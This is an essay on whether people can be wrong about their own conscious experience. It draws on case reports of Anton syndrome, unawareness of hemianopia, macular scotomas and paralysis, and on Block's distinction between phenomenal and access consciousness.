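# Can a person be conscious and systematically wrong about it? Evidence from brain damage and the neuron-replacement argument

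## What does it mean to be wrong about one's own experience?

People usually know what they are experiencing. Someone who says that a tooth hurts or that the room looks dark seldom needs correcting, and doctors and psychologists rely on such statements. But some people with brain damage make statements about their experience that seem to be false, and stand by them when corrected. Neurologists have described blind patients who say that they see, and others who deny seeing things they can still respond to. Philosophers have also imagined a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts, and have asked whether the person's experience could fade while they went on saying that nothing had changed. These cases bear on whether people's experience can differ from what they believe and say about it.

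*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 61 who came to hospital with headache and vomiting. A haemorrhage had damaged the back of his brain on the right side, and an older injury had already damaged the left. The two injuries left him with cortical blindness, which is loss of sight caused by damage to the brain's visual areas or pathways rather than to the eyes. His pupils still reacted to light, but he did not blink at a threatening movement, and he could identify objects only by touch. On his fifth day, after emergency surgery, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he followed simple commands. He also said that he could see. When the staff showed him a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. He also misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had been right. Neurologists call such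 unawareness of cortical blindness Anton syndrome. Most people with cortical blindness do not deny it, according to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, a report on another patient.

Ferreira and colleagues had no formal eye examination or neuropsychological testing of this man, and they could not exclude delirium. About a month after admission he acknowledged that his vision was reduced, and by then he could recognise objects held close to his face.

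He was wrong about the scissors and about how well he could recognise things by sight, but neither has to be an error about experience. His brain may have been producing a vivid image of a white coat with little or no usable input from his eyes. He would then have been right that he was having a visual experience, but wrong to take it for a view of the room. Or he may have had no visual experience at all and believed that he did, which would be a much stranger mistake. He may also never have considered the matter, and answered as someone who had been able to see all his life would. We can't tell from the bedside conversations which of these is true, because he could have given the same answers in each case.

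### Experience and access

The usual vocabulary for telling such cases apart comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept", a single word for several different things. He compared this to seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used one term for both heat and temperature. They found source A hotter than source B when they measured "degree of heat" by whether a source could melt paraffin, but B hotter when they measured it by how much ice a source could melt in a given time.

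Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to see, hear or feel something. Block conceded that he could not define it without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is point to examples, such as pains, tastes, and the difference between hearing a sound on the left and on the right. Block calls a state access-conscious if a representation of its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gave speech the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot speak, can have access-conscious states.

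Some people with damage to the visual cortex report no sight in part of the visual field, yet can guess well above chance what an experimenter has put there. This condition is called blindsight. Their guesses do not count as access on Block's definition, which includes the word "rational", because the patient cannot use the information as a premise until he has heard himself guess. To show what access without experience would look like, Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his head, as the answer to a problem might. He can reason from it and talk about it, but he says that it is nothing like seeing an X. Block did not claim that any such person exists.

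*How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block 1996) uses a refrigerator as a possible example of the opposite case, experience without access. When the refrigerator switches off, you notice, and you feel that you had been hearing the hum all along. One explanation is that you did hear it all along, but with too little attention to reason or speak about it. Block calls this one hypothesis among many. The hum might, for instance, have dropped out of both experience and access until the change brought it back.

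These examples separate the concepts of experience and access, but two concepts can refer to the same thing. Water and H2O are different concepts of the same substance, and Block allowed that experience and access might also turn out to be the same thing in the brain. Some philosophers doubt that even the concepts are distinct. In a 1995 reply to Block (abstract on PhilArchive), Jennifer Church suggested that the concept of a phenomenal property is just the concept of a property to which we have a special sort of access.

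### From stimulus to report

Access does not by itself amount to a belief about one's own mind. In Block's example, a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street during an intense conversation. At noon you might suddenly realise that there is, and has been, a noise outside, which is a thought about the street. Or you might realise that you have been *hearing* a noise, which is a thought about yourself. An introspective judgment is a belief of this second kind, about one's own current experience, whether or not one says it. A report is the outward statement or signal, such as a sentence, a nod or a button press, that conveys that judgment.

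Ordinarily, a stimulus causes an experience, the experience leads to a judgment, and the judgment leads to a report. Each of these steps can fail, as the example of a guest in a kitchen with a humming refrigerator shows.

- **Stimulus to experience.** The refrigerator is running, but the guest has grown so used to it that she no longer hears anything. Block himself worried that habituation might work like this, which is why he preferred the drill. The link can also fail the other way, if her ears are ringing after a concert and she "hears" a hum with the refrigerator unplugged.
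- **Experience to judgment.** The hum is there in her experience, but she is absorbed in talk, and when her host asks whether the kitchen is quiet she believes that it is. Or the refrigerator stopped a minute ago and she hears nothing, but she knows that it always hums, and she takes herself to be hearing it.
- **Judgment to report.** She knows perfectly well that she hears the hum, and says "lovely and quiet" to spare her host's feelings. Or she mishears the question.

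Only a break at the middle link makes a person wrong about their own experience. The guest with ringing ears is wrong about the refrigerator but right about what she hears, and the polite guest is not wrong about anything. The chain is a simplification, because people can answer a question about what they see from habit or expectation, without consulting their experience.

### False affirmation and false denial

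Leaving aside the details of what someone experiences, there are four combinations.

| | The person sincerely affirms the experience | The person sincerely denies the experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience present** | True affirmation | False denial |
| **Experience absent** | False affirmation | True denial |

A false affirmation is a sincere claim to have an experience that is absent or much weaker than claimed. The blind man's "I can see" is a candidate, if he meant it as a claim about his experience and he had little or no visual experience. A false denial is a sincere claim not to have an experience that one does have. The guest who thinks the kitchen is quiet would be making one if she was experiencing the hum.

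A conscious person who does not answer has not denied being conscious, and so is not wrong about it. People can be conscious and unable to respond, as they are in dreaming sleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine. Researchers can test for consciousness without relying on an answer by delivering a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measuring how complex the electrical response is. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), the neurologist Melanie Boly points out that the response is complex in both of these states and simple in deep dreamless sleep.

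When people lie about their experience, their judgment of it is intact but their report doesn't match that judgment. Ferreira and colleagues interpret their patient's descriptions as an attempt to reconcile missing visual information with an expectation that his sight is intact, "rather than deliberate fabrication". They inferred this from his behaviour rather than testing it, but it fits well with his readiness to misname objects in front of people who could see them.

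Forgetting is harder to separate from false denial. In experiments on change blindness, people look at an array of items, then at a second array in which one item is different, and they often fail to notice the change. But if a cue shown between the two arrays points to that item's position, they recognise the item well. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist and another contributor to Mudrik and colleagues, infers that they saw the whole first array in detail and that the second overwrote it, so they miss the change because they have forgotten the first array. But Stanislas Dehaene, also a contributor, cites experiments in which a cue made people conscious of a weak stimulus hundreds of milliseconds after it appeared, when it would otherwise have stayed invisible. If cues can do that, good performance after a cue does not prove that the experience came before the cue.

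### What four theories allow

Whether experience can occur without access depends on what experience is, and researchers disagree about that. Mudrik and colleagues collected statements from proponents of several leading theories after a public debate in 2022. Four of these theories matter most for the cases of false report.

Dehaene defends global workspace theory. On his account, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections, spread across frontal, parietal and other regions, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. This rules out experience without access, because global availability is what makes information conscious, but it allows experience without report, since speech is only one of the systems that can receive the broadcast.

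According to higher-order theories, which the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming presents, a perceptual state is conscious only if the brain also monitors or represents it. The brain can therefore have access to information about an apple, using and even broadcasting it, without any experience of the apple. The monitoring may be automatic and unavailable for report, so the theories don't strictly rule out an experience that the person couldn't describe.

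According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, visual experience occurs in the visual cortex. Signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without producing experience, which begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. Access and report require the signals to spread to frontal regions, but experience does not, so the theory allows experience without access.

Integrated information theory, which Boly represents, identifies an experience with the structure of cause and effect among the parts of a unified physical system. Φ (phi), the theory's measure of how much consciousness there is, comes from that structure. The theory doesn't require attention or cognition for experience, so it too allows experience without access.

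Whether a person is wrong about their own experience can depend on which theory of consciousness is right. In inattentional blindness, someone busy with a demanding task fails to report an object in plain view. Lamme holds that the person consciously saw it but either doesn't know this or doesn't remember it. Boly thinks the person may have experienced some of the object's simple features without experiencing what kind of thing it was. Dehaene and Fleming hold that the person did not consciously see the object, so "I didn't see anything" is true. Mudrik and colleagues report that the debaters could not agree on a criterion for identifying a conscious state, or on how to justify one. Lamme compared the situation to differences in taste. He also argued that we should sometimes trust good theories over our intuitions about our own minds, as we came to trust quantum physics over our intuitions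 about matter. Fleming replied that a counterintuitive claim about consciousness may simply no longer describe what it was supposed to explain.

Higher-order theories complicate the case of false affirmation. On the versions that Fleming calls "rich", the higher-order state fixes the whole content of the experience, even where it disagrees with the sensory state it is about. If the blind man had a higher-order state of this kind that represented him as seeing a white coat, he would experience seeing one, and his claim about his experience would be true. But Fleming insists that an explicit judgment about oneself is different from the higher-order state that makes a perception conscious, so believing that one sees does not guarantee visual experience.

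### Why reports are hard to overrule

Most of what we know about experience in the brain comes from asking people, or from training animals to answer. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema and his colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys while showing them a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. Neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly whether or not the monkey signalled that it had seen the dot. Prefrontal neurons showed the sudden ignition that Dehaene's theory predicts whenever the monkey signalled "seen", even on trials with no dot. Dehaene concludes that the visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception, because their activity does not distinguish seen from unseen. But the researchers sorted the trials into seen and unseen by the monkeys' reports. If a monkey sometimes had a faint experience and still signalled "no", those trials would have been counted as unseen.

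Lamme takes this possibility seriously because of his own work with monkeys. He found that recurrent activity in the visual cortex varied with how visible a stimulus was, but no longer matched the animal's answer when the response criterion (how strong a signal had to be before the animal answered "seen") changed. He concluded, contrary to Dehaene, that the activity corresponds to the experience and that the answer is a further step.

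Anyone who says that a report is false therefore needs evidence of another kind. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2008), Block proposed starting with clear cases, where people are completely confident and nobody has reason to doubt them, finding the kind of brain activity that underlies experience there, and then looking for the same activity where reports are missing. But in the clear cases people have access as well as experience, so those cases alone cannot show whether the machinery of access is part of the experience or only lets people report it. Block was optimistic in *Two neural correlates of consciousness* that experiments could separate access from experience, particularly with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's ability to detect a stimulus from their willingness to say "yes". The philosopher Katalin Balog,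 by contrast, argues in *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma* that scientific evidence cannot settle the matter, whether or not the concept of experience already implies access.

If her argument works, there can be no general proof that experience needs access or that it can occur without it, but some reports can still be more credible than others. Block called introspection the first word on experience, not the last, and a patient's behaviour, injuries and later statements can strengthen or weaken his report. For the man with the scissors, the missing blink and the misnamed objects show that he was getting very little information from his eyes, but not whether he had an image of a white coat. The scans are more relevant, since they show damage at the back of the brain on both sides, where Lamme's theory places visual experience. But some of that tissue must have survived,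 because part of his sight came back.

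## What do people who do not notice their blindness get wrong?

The man who took a pair of scissors for a white coat had a condition that the Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton described in 1899, in patients who were blind or deaf from brain damage and did not perceive it. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski later used the word anosognosia for this kind of unawareness, and it now covers unawareness of any of one's own deficits after brain damage or disease. Centuries earlier, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind without knowing it and kept asking to change rooms because she thought hers were too dark.

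Modern patients differ in what they say. *Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg and colleagues, 1995) describes a woman whose strokes had destroyed almost all of her primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an examiner held up a comb, she called it a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the image could be coming from her memory, with no exercise book there, and she replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

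Other patients describe nothing. In a case that Michel and colleagues take from the neurologist David Levine, a patient would not try to say how many fingers the doctor was holding up. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, the patient raised his voice and insisted that he could.

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes a woman of 83 who walked into objects but maintained that she could see them. When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. She felt for the cutlery on her tray and let the staff help her eat, while still denying that her sight was impaired. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes a man of 76 who asked someone to open a door that was already wide open. When asked where the door was, he pointed the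 wrong way, and he could not find his doctor's outstretched hand. Recordings of his brain's electrical activity showed no response to visual stimulation of either eye, but he was adamant that he could see.

Most people with Anton syndrome have damage to both occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, and strokes are the most common cause. The damage usually includes the primary visual cortex and the visual association areas next to it, and can extend into the parietal and temporal lobes, according to *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*. In rare cases the damage is further forward, such as when a frontal tumour presses on the optic tract. Those patients have usually had prefrontal damage as well.

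The blindness typically comes on suddenly. Patients then become aware of it over days or weeks, occasionally years, and generally stay aware. Whether sight returns depends on the cause. Maddula and colleagues note good recoveries after dangerously high blood pressure or a temporary shortage of blood to the brain, but expect less recovery where occipital tissue has died. A 2024 review of 72 cases, cited by Ferreira and colleagues, found some improvement in 45.8% of patients, but that figure combines different kinds of improvement and does not measure recovered sight. Ferreira and colleagues' own patient could recognise objects and colours and count fingers by the fifth month, but still had tunnel vision after 28 months.

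### How common is unawareness of lost vision?

Anton syndrome is rare, but many people fail to notice smaller losses of sight. *Placebo effect after visual restitution training* reports that hemianopia, blindness in one half of the visual field, affects 20 to 50% of stroke patients. Estimates of how many people with hemianopia are unaware of it range from 19% to 88%.

Some of that spread probably comes from when the researchers tested their patients. Celesia and colleagues examined patients within 24 hours of the stroke and found 62% unaware. Baier and colleagues examined theirs within a week and found 19% unaware. If many patients discover the loss in the first few days, by bumping into things or failing a doctor's test, the later figure would be lower. But these were different patients in different hospitals, and nobody followed one group from the first day to the seventh. Dementia can't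 explain the 62% figure, because Celesia and colleagues excluded people with psychiatric disorders, among which Michel and colleagues count dementia.

The estimates also depend on which patients are tested. The 88% comes from a study by Bisiach and colleagues of people with right-hemisphere damage. Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, tested 29 people after a first stroke and found 12 (41%) unaware, all with right-hemisphere damage. Studies that recruit only such patients will therefore tend to find more unawareness. What researchers ask also matters. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites in support of the low estimate a cohort of 479 patients with field loss, 16% of whom did not complain of it. But a patient can notice a loss without complaining, or complain of "blurred" sight without knowing that half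 the view is missing.

Unlike some patients with Anton syndrome, people with hemianopia seldom describe objects that aren't there. They often accept that they have lost part of their sight once a doctor maps their visual field and shows them the result, but even then, a few remain unaware for months.

People can also fail to notice blindness caused by eye disease. Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina and can leave a blind area, or scotoma, in the middle of the view. In *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker questioned 153 consecutive patients at the start of their first visit for low-vision rehabilitation. They asked whether the patients could see any blind spots, and whether anything had happened to make them think they had some. They then tested for blind areas by flashing small spots of laser light on white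 paper while the patient looked with both eyes open.

Of the 153 patients, 134 had a scotoma at or near the centre of gaze, and 75 of those 134 (56%) were completely unaware of it. In about a quarter of the 134, the area was less sensitive rather than fully blind, but some patients were unaware of dense scotomas up to 30 degrees across. The unaware patients knew they had "bad vision", but had no sense of a hole in it and no memory of things disappearing.

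Most of the remaining 59 could not see a hole either, but they had worked out that something was missing because letters vanished as they read. One woman was trying to step on a cockroach when it ran into her blind area, and she had to wait until it came out. Only two patients ever saw the defect itself, briefly, on waking. Those with some awareness made fewer reading errors than the unaware (3.3 per block of 16 items, against 5.4), though it isn't clear whether knowing about the gap helped them read or whether careful readers were more likely to find it. Scotoma size made no significant difference to awareness.

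Some figures for eye disease measure whether people know they have the disease, rather than whether they notice lost vision. Michel and colleagues note that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma, in which pressure in the eye damages the optic nerve, know that they have it. They also cite rates of 84% and 98% for unawareness in macular degeneration, but at least one of these, from a survey of elderly Koreans, seems to concern whether people knew they had the disease. Someone in the early stages may have no blind area to notice. *Most Adults With AMD Unaware of Diagnosis*, in Physician's Weekly, summarises a study of 5,553 adults in which 11.6% of those with early macular degeneration knew of their disease, against 59.2% of those with late disease. Fletcher and colleagues' 56% is more useful here because they looked for blind areas and asked people about them.

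People can also lose colour vision through brain damage and not realise it. Michel and colleagues describe a man, studied by von Arx and colleagues, who said that objects of various colours were all greyish. When the researchers confronted him with his loss, he was astonished and blamed poor lighting. When they asked whether he had had trouble eating colourless food, he said no, because you just know what colour your food is, and gave spinach as an example. He became aware of the deficit over the next two months, as his colour vision came back.

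### Testing the explanations

Anton suggested that damage disconnects the visual areas from the language areas, so patients make up answers because their language areas receive no visual information. If so, patients who cannot report their blindness might still show in other ways that they are aware of it. But Zukić and colleagues' patient pointed in the wrong direction for the door, which is not a failure of speech. Maddula and colleagues' patient is a less clear case, because she searched for her cutlery by touch and accepted help, as a person who knew she was blind would. The man who lost colour vision is a better test. He could say how things looked to him, so his language areas were receiving visual information, yet he was unaware that anything had changed.

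Motivated denial, in which a patient denies blindness because the truth is unbearable, does not fit the many people with hemianopia who accept their loss once they have seen the evidence. All of Klingbeil and colleagues' unaware patients had right-sided brain damage, and it would be odd for a need to protect oneself to depend on which side was injured. Motivated denial is harder to rule out in Anton syndrome. The patient who raised his voice may have been defending himself against bad news, but a man who sincerely believed he could see would also be annoyed by a doctor who kept doubting it.

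Goldenberg and colleagues proposed that their patient confused mental images with sight. They could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had just heard or felt, as though she had turned the sound or touch into a picture. Redlich and Bonvicini had made a similar suggestion in 1907, giving the example of a blind patient who hears someone strike a match, or feels its warmth, and believes that he sees it. Visual imagery can survive the brain damage that causes cortical blindness. Goldenberg's patient correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects. Chatterjee and Southwood, in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995), concluded from three cortically blind patients that people can recall visual images without the primary visual cortex. Goldenberg and colleagues were more cautious, because small islands of that cortex had survived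 in their patient and might have been necessary for her imagery.

Images alone would not make anyone deny blindness, though. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost their sight and have elaborate visual hallucinations, yet they know they are blind. A patient who is misled by images must therefore also have impaired reality monitoring, the ability to tell what the brain has generated from what has come in through the eyes. But many patients who deny their blindness never describe anything that isn't there. Michel and colleagues add that if images were always responsible, recovering patients should report that the images had stopped or that they now recognised them as imaginary, and patients have not specifically reported either.

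Neglect, a disorder of attention in which people fail to notice or respond to things on one side, cannot explain every case of unawareness. A man who cannot attend to his left would be unlikely to discover that he no longer sees there, and neglect often follows right-hemisphere damage, which would fit Klingbeil and colleagues' finding. But researchers have found hemianopia patients who have neglect without unawareness and others who have unawareness without neglect. Some unaware patients also turn their eyes and head towards the missing side, which someone who neglected that side would not do. Neglect of one side also cannot explain unawareness of a scotoma in the centre of the view, or of the loss of colour everywhere. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who had lost the upper half of his visual field and insisted that nothing was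 wrong with his sight. He was somewhat inattentive to the left, but his blind area extended across both sides.

Memory loss plausibly explains why some patients do not notice their blindness. *On Anosognosia* reports on a 64-year-old man who became totally blind after a stroke and persistently denied it. He also had a Korsakow-type psychosis, which involves severe memory loss and often leads patients to invent memories to fill the gaps. Such a patient might forget what seeing was like, or forget each failure to see soon afterwards. But most people with Anton syndrome learn that they are blind and go on knowing it, which would be surprising if they could not retain new information. Klingbeil and colleagues also found no significant difference in memory between patients who were aware of their hemianopia and those who were not.

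### How does anyone notice a loss of vision?

None of these explanations fits every case, and Michel and colleagues think the cases have different causes. They follow Levine in holding that a loss of vision is not obvious to the person who suffers it, and that they have to infer it. In their framework, noticing a loss takes three steps. The brain forms an expectation of the input that normal vision would provide. It compares this expectation with the actual visual input, and a mismatch produces an error signal. The person then takes the error into account in judging how well they can see. This last step is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states and performance. Someone who receives no error signal goes on believing what they believed before, usually that their sight is normal.

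Suppose a stroke destroys the visual cortex in a woman's right hemisphere, and she loses the left half of her visual field. To notice the loss, she would have to expect something on the left and fail to see it. But the cortex she lost may be the cortex that would have produced that expectation. If so, she neither expects nor sees anything on the left, and there is no mismatch to notice. When a doctor asks whether her sight has changed, she tries to remember how things used to look. Remembering a view uses some of the same visual areas, so the remembered view may also lack its left side and seem to match what she sees now. She notices no difference, so she says her sight is fine.

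She may find out later, when she walks into the left side of a doorway or the doctor shows her a map of her visual field with half of it blank. She can use this evidence to revise her belief even though her visual system never registered a mismatch. Turning her head more often could delay the discovery, because she would see more of the room and bump into fewer things, but she might also find out sooner if she noticed that she was doing it and wondered why.

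Glaucoma can go unnoticed for a different reason. It develops over 10 to 15 years, beginning with a blurring at the edges of the visual field. The cortex is undamaged, so a man with glaucoma can still form expectations and compare them with what he sees. But his expectations constantly adapt to what he has seen recently. His sight this month is almost exactly as good as last month's, so he finds no mismatch and goes on believing that he sees normally, even though his sight has become much worse over the decade. Michel and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people miss a large change in a picture because it happens slowly. One glaucoma patient told researchers, "If I had symptoms, I might be worried", and some patients claimed that their vision was better than before the disease.

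Imagery affects the comparison step. If the brain fills in missing input with a plausible picture, and the patient does not recognise that picture as imagined, nothing contradicts the expectation.

Some people may receive an error signal but fail at the last step, revising their judgment. This is perhaps because of prefrontal damage, which would help explain why the rare patients who deny a blindness that began outside the visual cortex often have it. Klingbeil and colleagues looked for a milder weakness of this sort using riddles, in which participants guessed a word from five successive clues and rated their confidence after each. Patients who were unaware of their hemianopia were more confident than aware patients and healthy controls after the first two clues, when they had little information. Earlier researchers had found something similar in people unaware of their paralysis. Klingbeil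 and colleagues tested their patients only after the stroke, so they could not tell whether it caused the overconfidence.

If Michel and colleagues are right, patients should be more likely to notice a partial loss than a complete one, because noticing requires some working visual machinery. Several cases fit this prediction. The man who had lost colour vision became aware of the loss as colour returned, and some people with Anton syndrome, including Ferreira and colleagues' patient, acknowledged their loss at about the time they started to see again. Towards the end of her hospital stay, Maddula and colleagues' patient asked a nurse to light some candles because the room was dark, which her doctors took as a sign that she had recovered some perception of light. She had apparently noticed that something was missing but, like Harpaste, blamed the room. Zukić and colleagues' patient arrived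 with half his visual field gone and no sign of anosognosia, but after a second stroke took the other half, he began to insist that he could see.

These cases are suggestive, but a brain recovering from a stroke improves in many ways, and better attention or memory could produce the insight just as well as better sight. Also, most cortically blind people do not deny their blindness, so a lesion that removes sight must often leave them able to discover the loss. Michel and colleagues have to suppose that the damage differs between the two groups, or that those who deny their blindness have a further problem in memory or metacognition. They may well be right. But because failures are possible at three different steps, they can fit their framework to almost any single patient after the fact, so the prediction about partial loss is an important test.

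### What is the mistake about?

Michel and colleagues argue that these patients' beliefs fail to reflect drastic changes in their experience. That seems right, but a person can miss such a change and still be right about what they are experiencing now. The man who had lost colour vision said that things were greyish. If they looked grey to him, he described his experience correctly, although he wrongly blamed the lighting and did not realise that his own vision had changed. To realise this, he would have needed to remember accurately how things used to look, as well as know how they looked at the time.

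The patients with macular degeneration who said they saw no hole in their vision were probably right as well. Missing input does not have to produce an experience of something missing; nobody sees a black region behind their own head, for example. But these patients were unaware of a gap in what they could detect, and they may have overestimated how much of a scene they were taking in.

Hemianopia is harder to judge. A patient who says "my sight is fine" is wrong about how well he can see. Whether he is also wrong about his experience depends on whether he believes he is experiencing things on the blind side, and the usual question of whether he has noticed any defect doesn't settle that. Some people with hemianopia report seeing a complete shape when half of it falls in the blind field. If their brains are filling in the other half, they may really experience the whole shape and be mistaken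 about what is in front of them rather than about their experience. But there is no evidence that anyone fills in an entire half of the visual field this way.

The woman with the comb is the best candidate for someone who had an experience and mistook its source. Her claims followed sounds and touches that could have prompted a mental image, and she correctly answered questions about how things look. Her answers about colour are weaker evidence than they seem, because the man who knew that spinach is green could have given some of them without picturing anything. Her answers about the shapes of letters are harder to explain that way.

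Even if she did have a mental image of an exercise book, she may have been wrong about what the experience was like. Most people's mental images are fainter and less stable than sight, and her statements don't show whether hers were too. If hers were as vivid as her sight had once been, she had no reason to describe them differently and was wrong only about their source. But if they were as faint as most people's and she judged that she was seeing, she was also wrong about the experience itself.

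A claim to see is most fully false when the person has no visual experience at all. The most plausible example is the patient who would not guess at the number of fingers. He described no object, and his refusal suggests that he experienced nothing resembling fingers. In Michel and colleagues' framework, he could have said that he saw well because he could no longer form the expectation that would have exposed the loss, and so kept the belief he had held all his life. His claim would then be false even though no image had misled him. But his silence about objects is only weak evidence that he had no images. He may also have been describing his eyesight in general, as a person with closed eyes can truthfully say "I see well".

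Other patients may have had a mental image or may equally have guessed, since anyone in a hospital knows roughly what doctors wear. Maddula and colleagues' patient gave a wrong answer about a tie, Ferreira and colleagues' patient reported a white coat, and Zukić and colleagues' patient gave a completely wrong description of his doctor. Unlike Goldenberg and colleagues, the doctors in these cases did not trace the answers to particular sounds or touches, or test their patients' imagery separately.

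A finding by Carota and colleagues complicates the idea that such patients have no visual experience. Their patient made no deliberate response to anything shown in his blind upper field. But he reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower field when an identical one had first appeared above it, so his brain was still processing some of what fell in the blind area. They suggest that such residual processing, together with right-hemisphere damage, may be necessary for a person to deny blindness on both sides. If that processing gave him some faint experience, his claim to see would have been exaggerated rather than wholly false, but we can't tell from his faster reactions whether it did.

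### Were these patients thinking clearly?

The philosopher David Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument depends on whether a rational person could be badly wrong about their own experience, so the patients' general mental condition matters. The best evidence of clear thinking comes from people who have lost only part of their sight. Klingbeil and colleagues found no significant difference between aware and unaware patients in global cognitive impairment, mental flexibility or memory, although with 29 patients they could have missed a modest one. Celesia and colleagues excluded people with dementia and found that 62% of the remaining patients were unaware of their loss. Fletcher and colleagues did not report cognitive tests, but all 153 of their patients understood and completed the visual field test.

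The evidence on Anton syndrome is much poorer. The man in *On Anosognosia* had a psychosis, and several of the patients with frontal damage had cognitive or behavioural problems. Maddula and colleagues' patient had mild dementia, though her doctors did not think it had influenced the diagnosis. Ferreira and colleagues' patient could answer simple questions but may have been delirious. We therefore know least about the thinking of people who may be making false affirmations, because researchers have done their most careful tests mostly on people whose mistake may not be about their present experience.

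Michel and colleagues cite one patient with Anton syndrome, described by Davis and colleagues in 2009, whose cognition was preserved despite several strokes. Such a patient might still have a narrower impairment, since someone can do well on tests of memory and reasoning but be poor at judging their own performance, as the overconfident patients in Klingbeil and colleagues' riddle test were.

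## What does unawareness of paralysis show about felt movement and touch?

A blind man who says he can see may be talking about his eyesight in general, so it is hard to know what experience he is claiming. With a paralyzed patient, an examiner can ask a more precise question: whether the arm moved just now. Some patients who have been asked to lift a paralyzed arm say that it moved, even though the examiner saw it stay still.

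Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, usually after a stroke. Most patients known to be unaware of it have damage to the right half of the brain and paralysis on the left side of the body. The philosophical chapter *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* reprints an interview by the neuropsychologist Anna Berti and her colleagues with one of these patients, an 80-year-old woman known as C.C. The examiner held up a finger and asked C.C. to touch it with her left hand. She did not move, but said she had touched it. When asked to clap, she raised her right hand to the middle of her body and moved it as if it were striking the left. When the examiner pointed out that there had been no sound, C.C. replied, "I never make any noise."

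Other patients deny the paralysis without claiming to move. The review *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025) reports that about a third of patients claimed to have moved when they tried to use one arm, and about half when they tried to use both. A patient who says "There is nothing wrong with my arm" is expressing a belief about an ability, which he could hold simply because nothing has yet changed his mind. The claim "I have just touched your finger" is a better place to look for an illusory experience, because it describes something that supposedly just happened.

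Unawareness of paralysis usually passes. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates of 32% very soon after right-hemisphere damage, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) gives a rate of 10–18% among acute stroke patients with weakness on one side.

### The motor-control account

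A healthy woman who raises her arm with her eyes shut knows straight away that it is going up. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a model of how she knows.

1. She forms an intention to raise her arm, and her brain prepares commands for the muscles.
2. Her brain uses a copy of those commands to predict what the movement will feel like.
3. A mechanism known as the comparator checks the prediction against the signals that come back from the arm and the eyes.
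4. If the two differ by enough, the comparator produces an error signal, and she can notice that the movement has gone wrong.

On this model her awareness of moving comes mostly from the prediction, and feedback matters mainly when it contradicts the prediction. Some experiments on healthy people support this. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes one by Haggard and Magno, who used a magnetic pulse to disturb the motor cortex just as people were about to move a hand. The pulse delayed the movement considerably but had little effect on when people thought they had moved.

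Now suppose a stroke paralyses the woman's arm but leaves her able to intend movements and predict how they will feel. When she tries to raise the arm, her brain predicts the feeling of it rising, and she will believe it rose unless an error signal corrects her. The model resembles Michel and colleagues' framework for lost vision, except that here the expectation comes from the patient's own intention, so an experimenter can produce or prevent it by changing the instructions.

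Researchers disagree about which step fails. Kenneth Heilman and his colleagues proposed that patients don't form the intention to move. Without an intention there is no prediction, so the comparator, though intact, detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed that intention and prediction are normal but that the patient lacks the feedback that would contradict the prediction, because the stroke has damaged the relevant brain areas or because she neglects that side. Berti and her colleagues think that the comparator itself is damaged. It might also still work but need a much larger mismatch than usual to register an error. Preston and Newport tested that idea in healthy people in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (2014). Participants became worse at detecting errors in their own movements after training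 with unreliable visual feedback.

Heilman's version explains why someone might fail to discover that she is paralysed. But as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out, it doesn't explain why she would think she had moved.

### Do the patients really try to move?

Early attempts to find out used muscle recordings. The chest muscles on both sides normally contract when a person squeezes with either hand. When Heilman's group asked one unaware patient to squeeze with his weak hand, neither side contracted, which suggested that he had not intended to squeeze. Berti and her colleagues replied that this man could squeeze a little, so he was not fully paralysed. They recorded neck muscles in another patient and found the activity that goes with trying to reach. The two results conflict and each comes from a single patient, so they are weak evidence about whether unaware patients intend to move.

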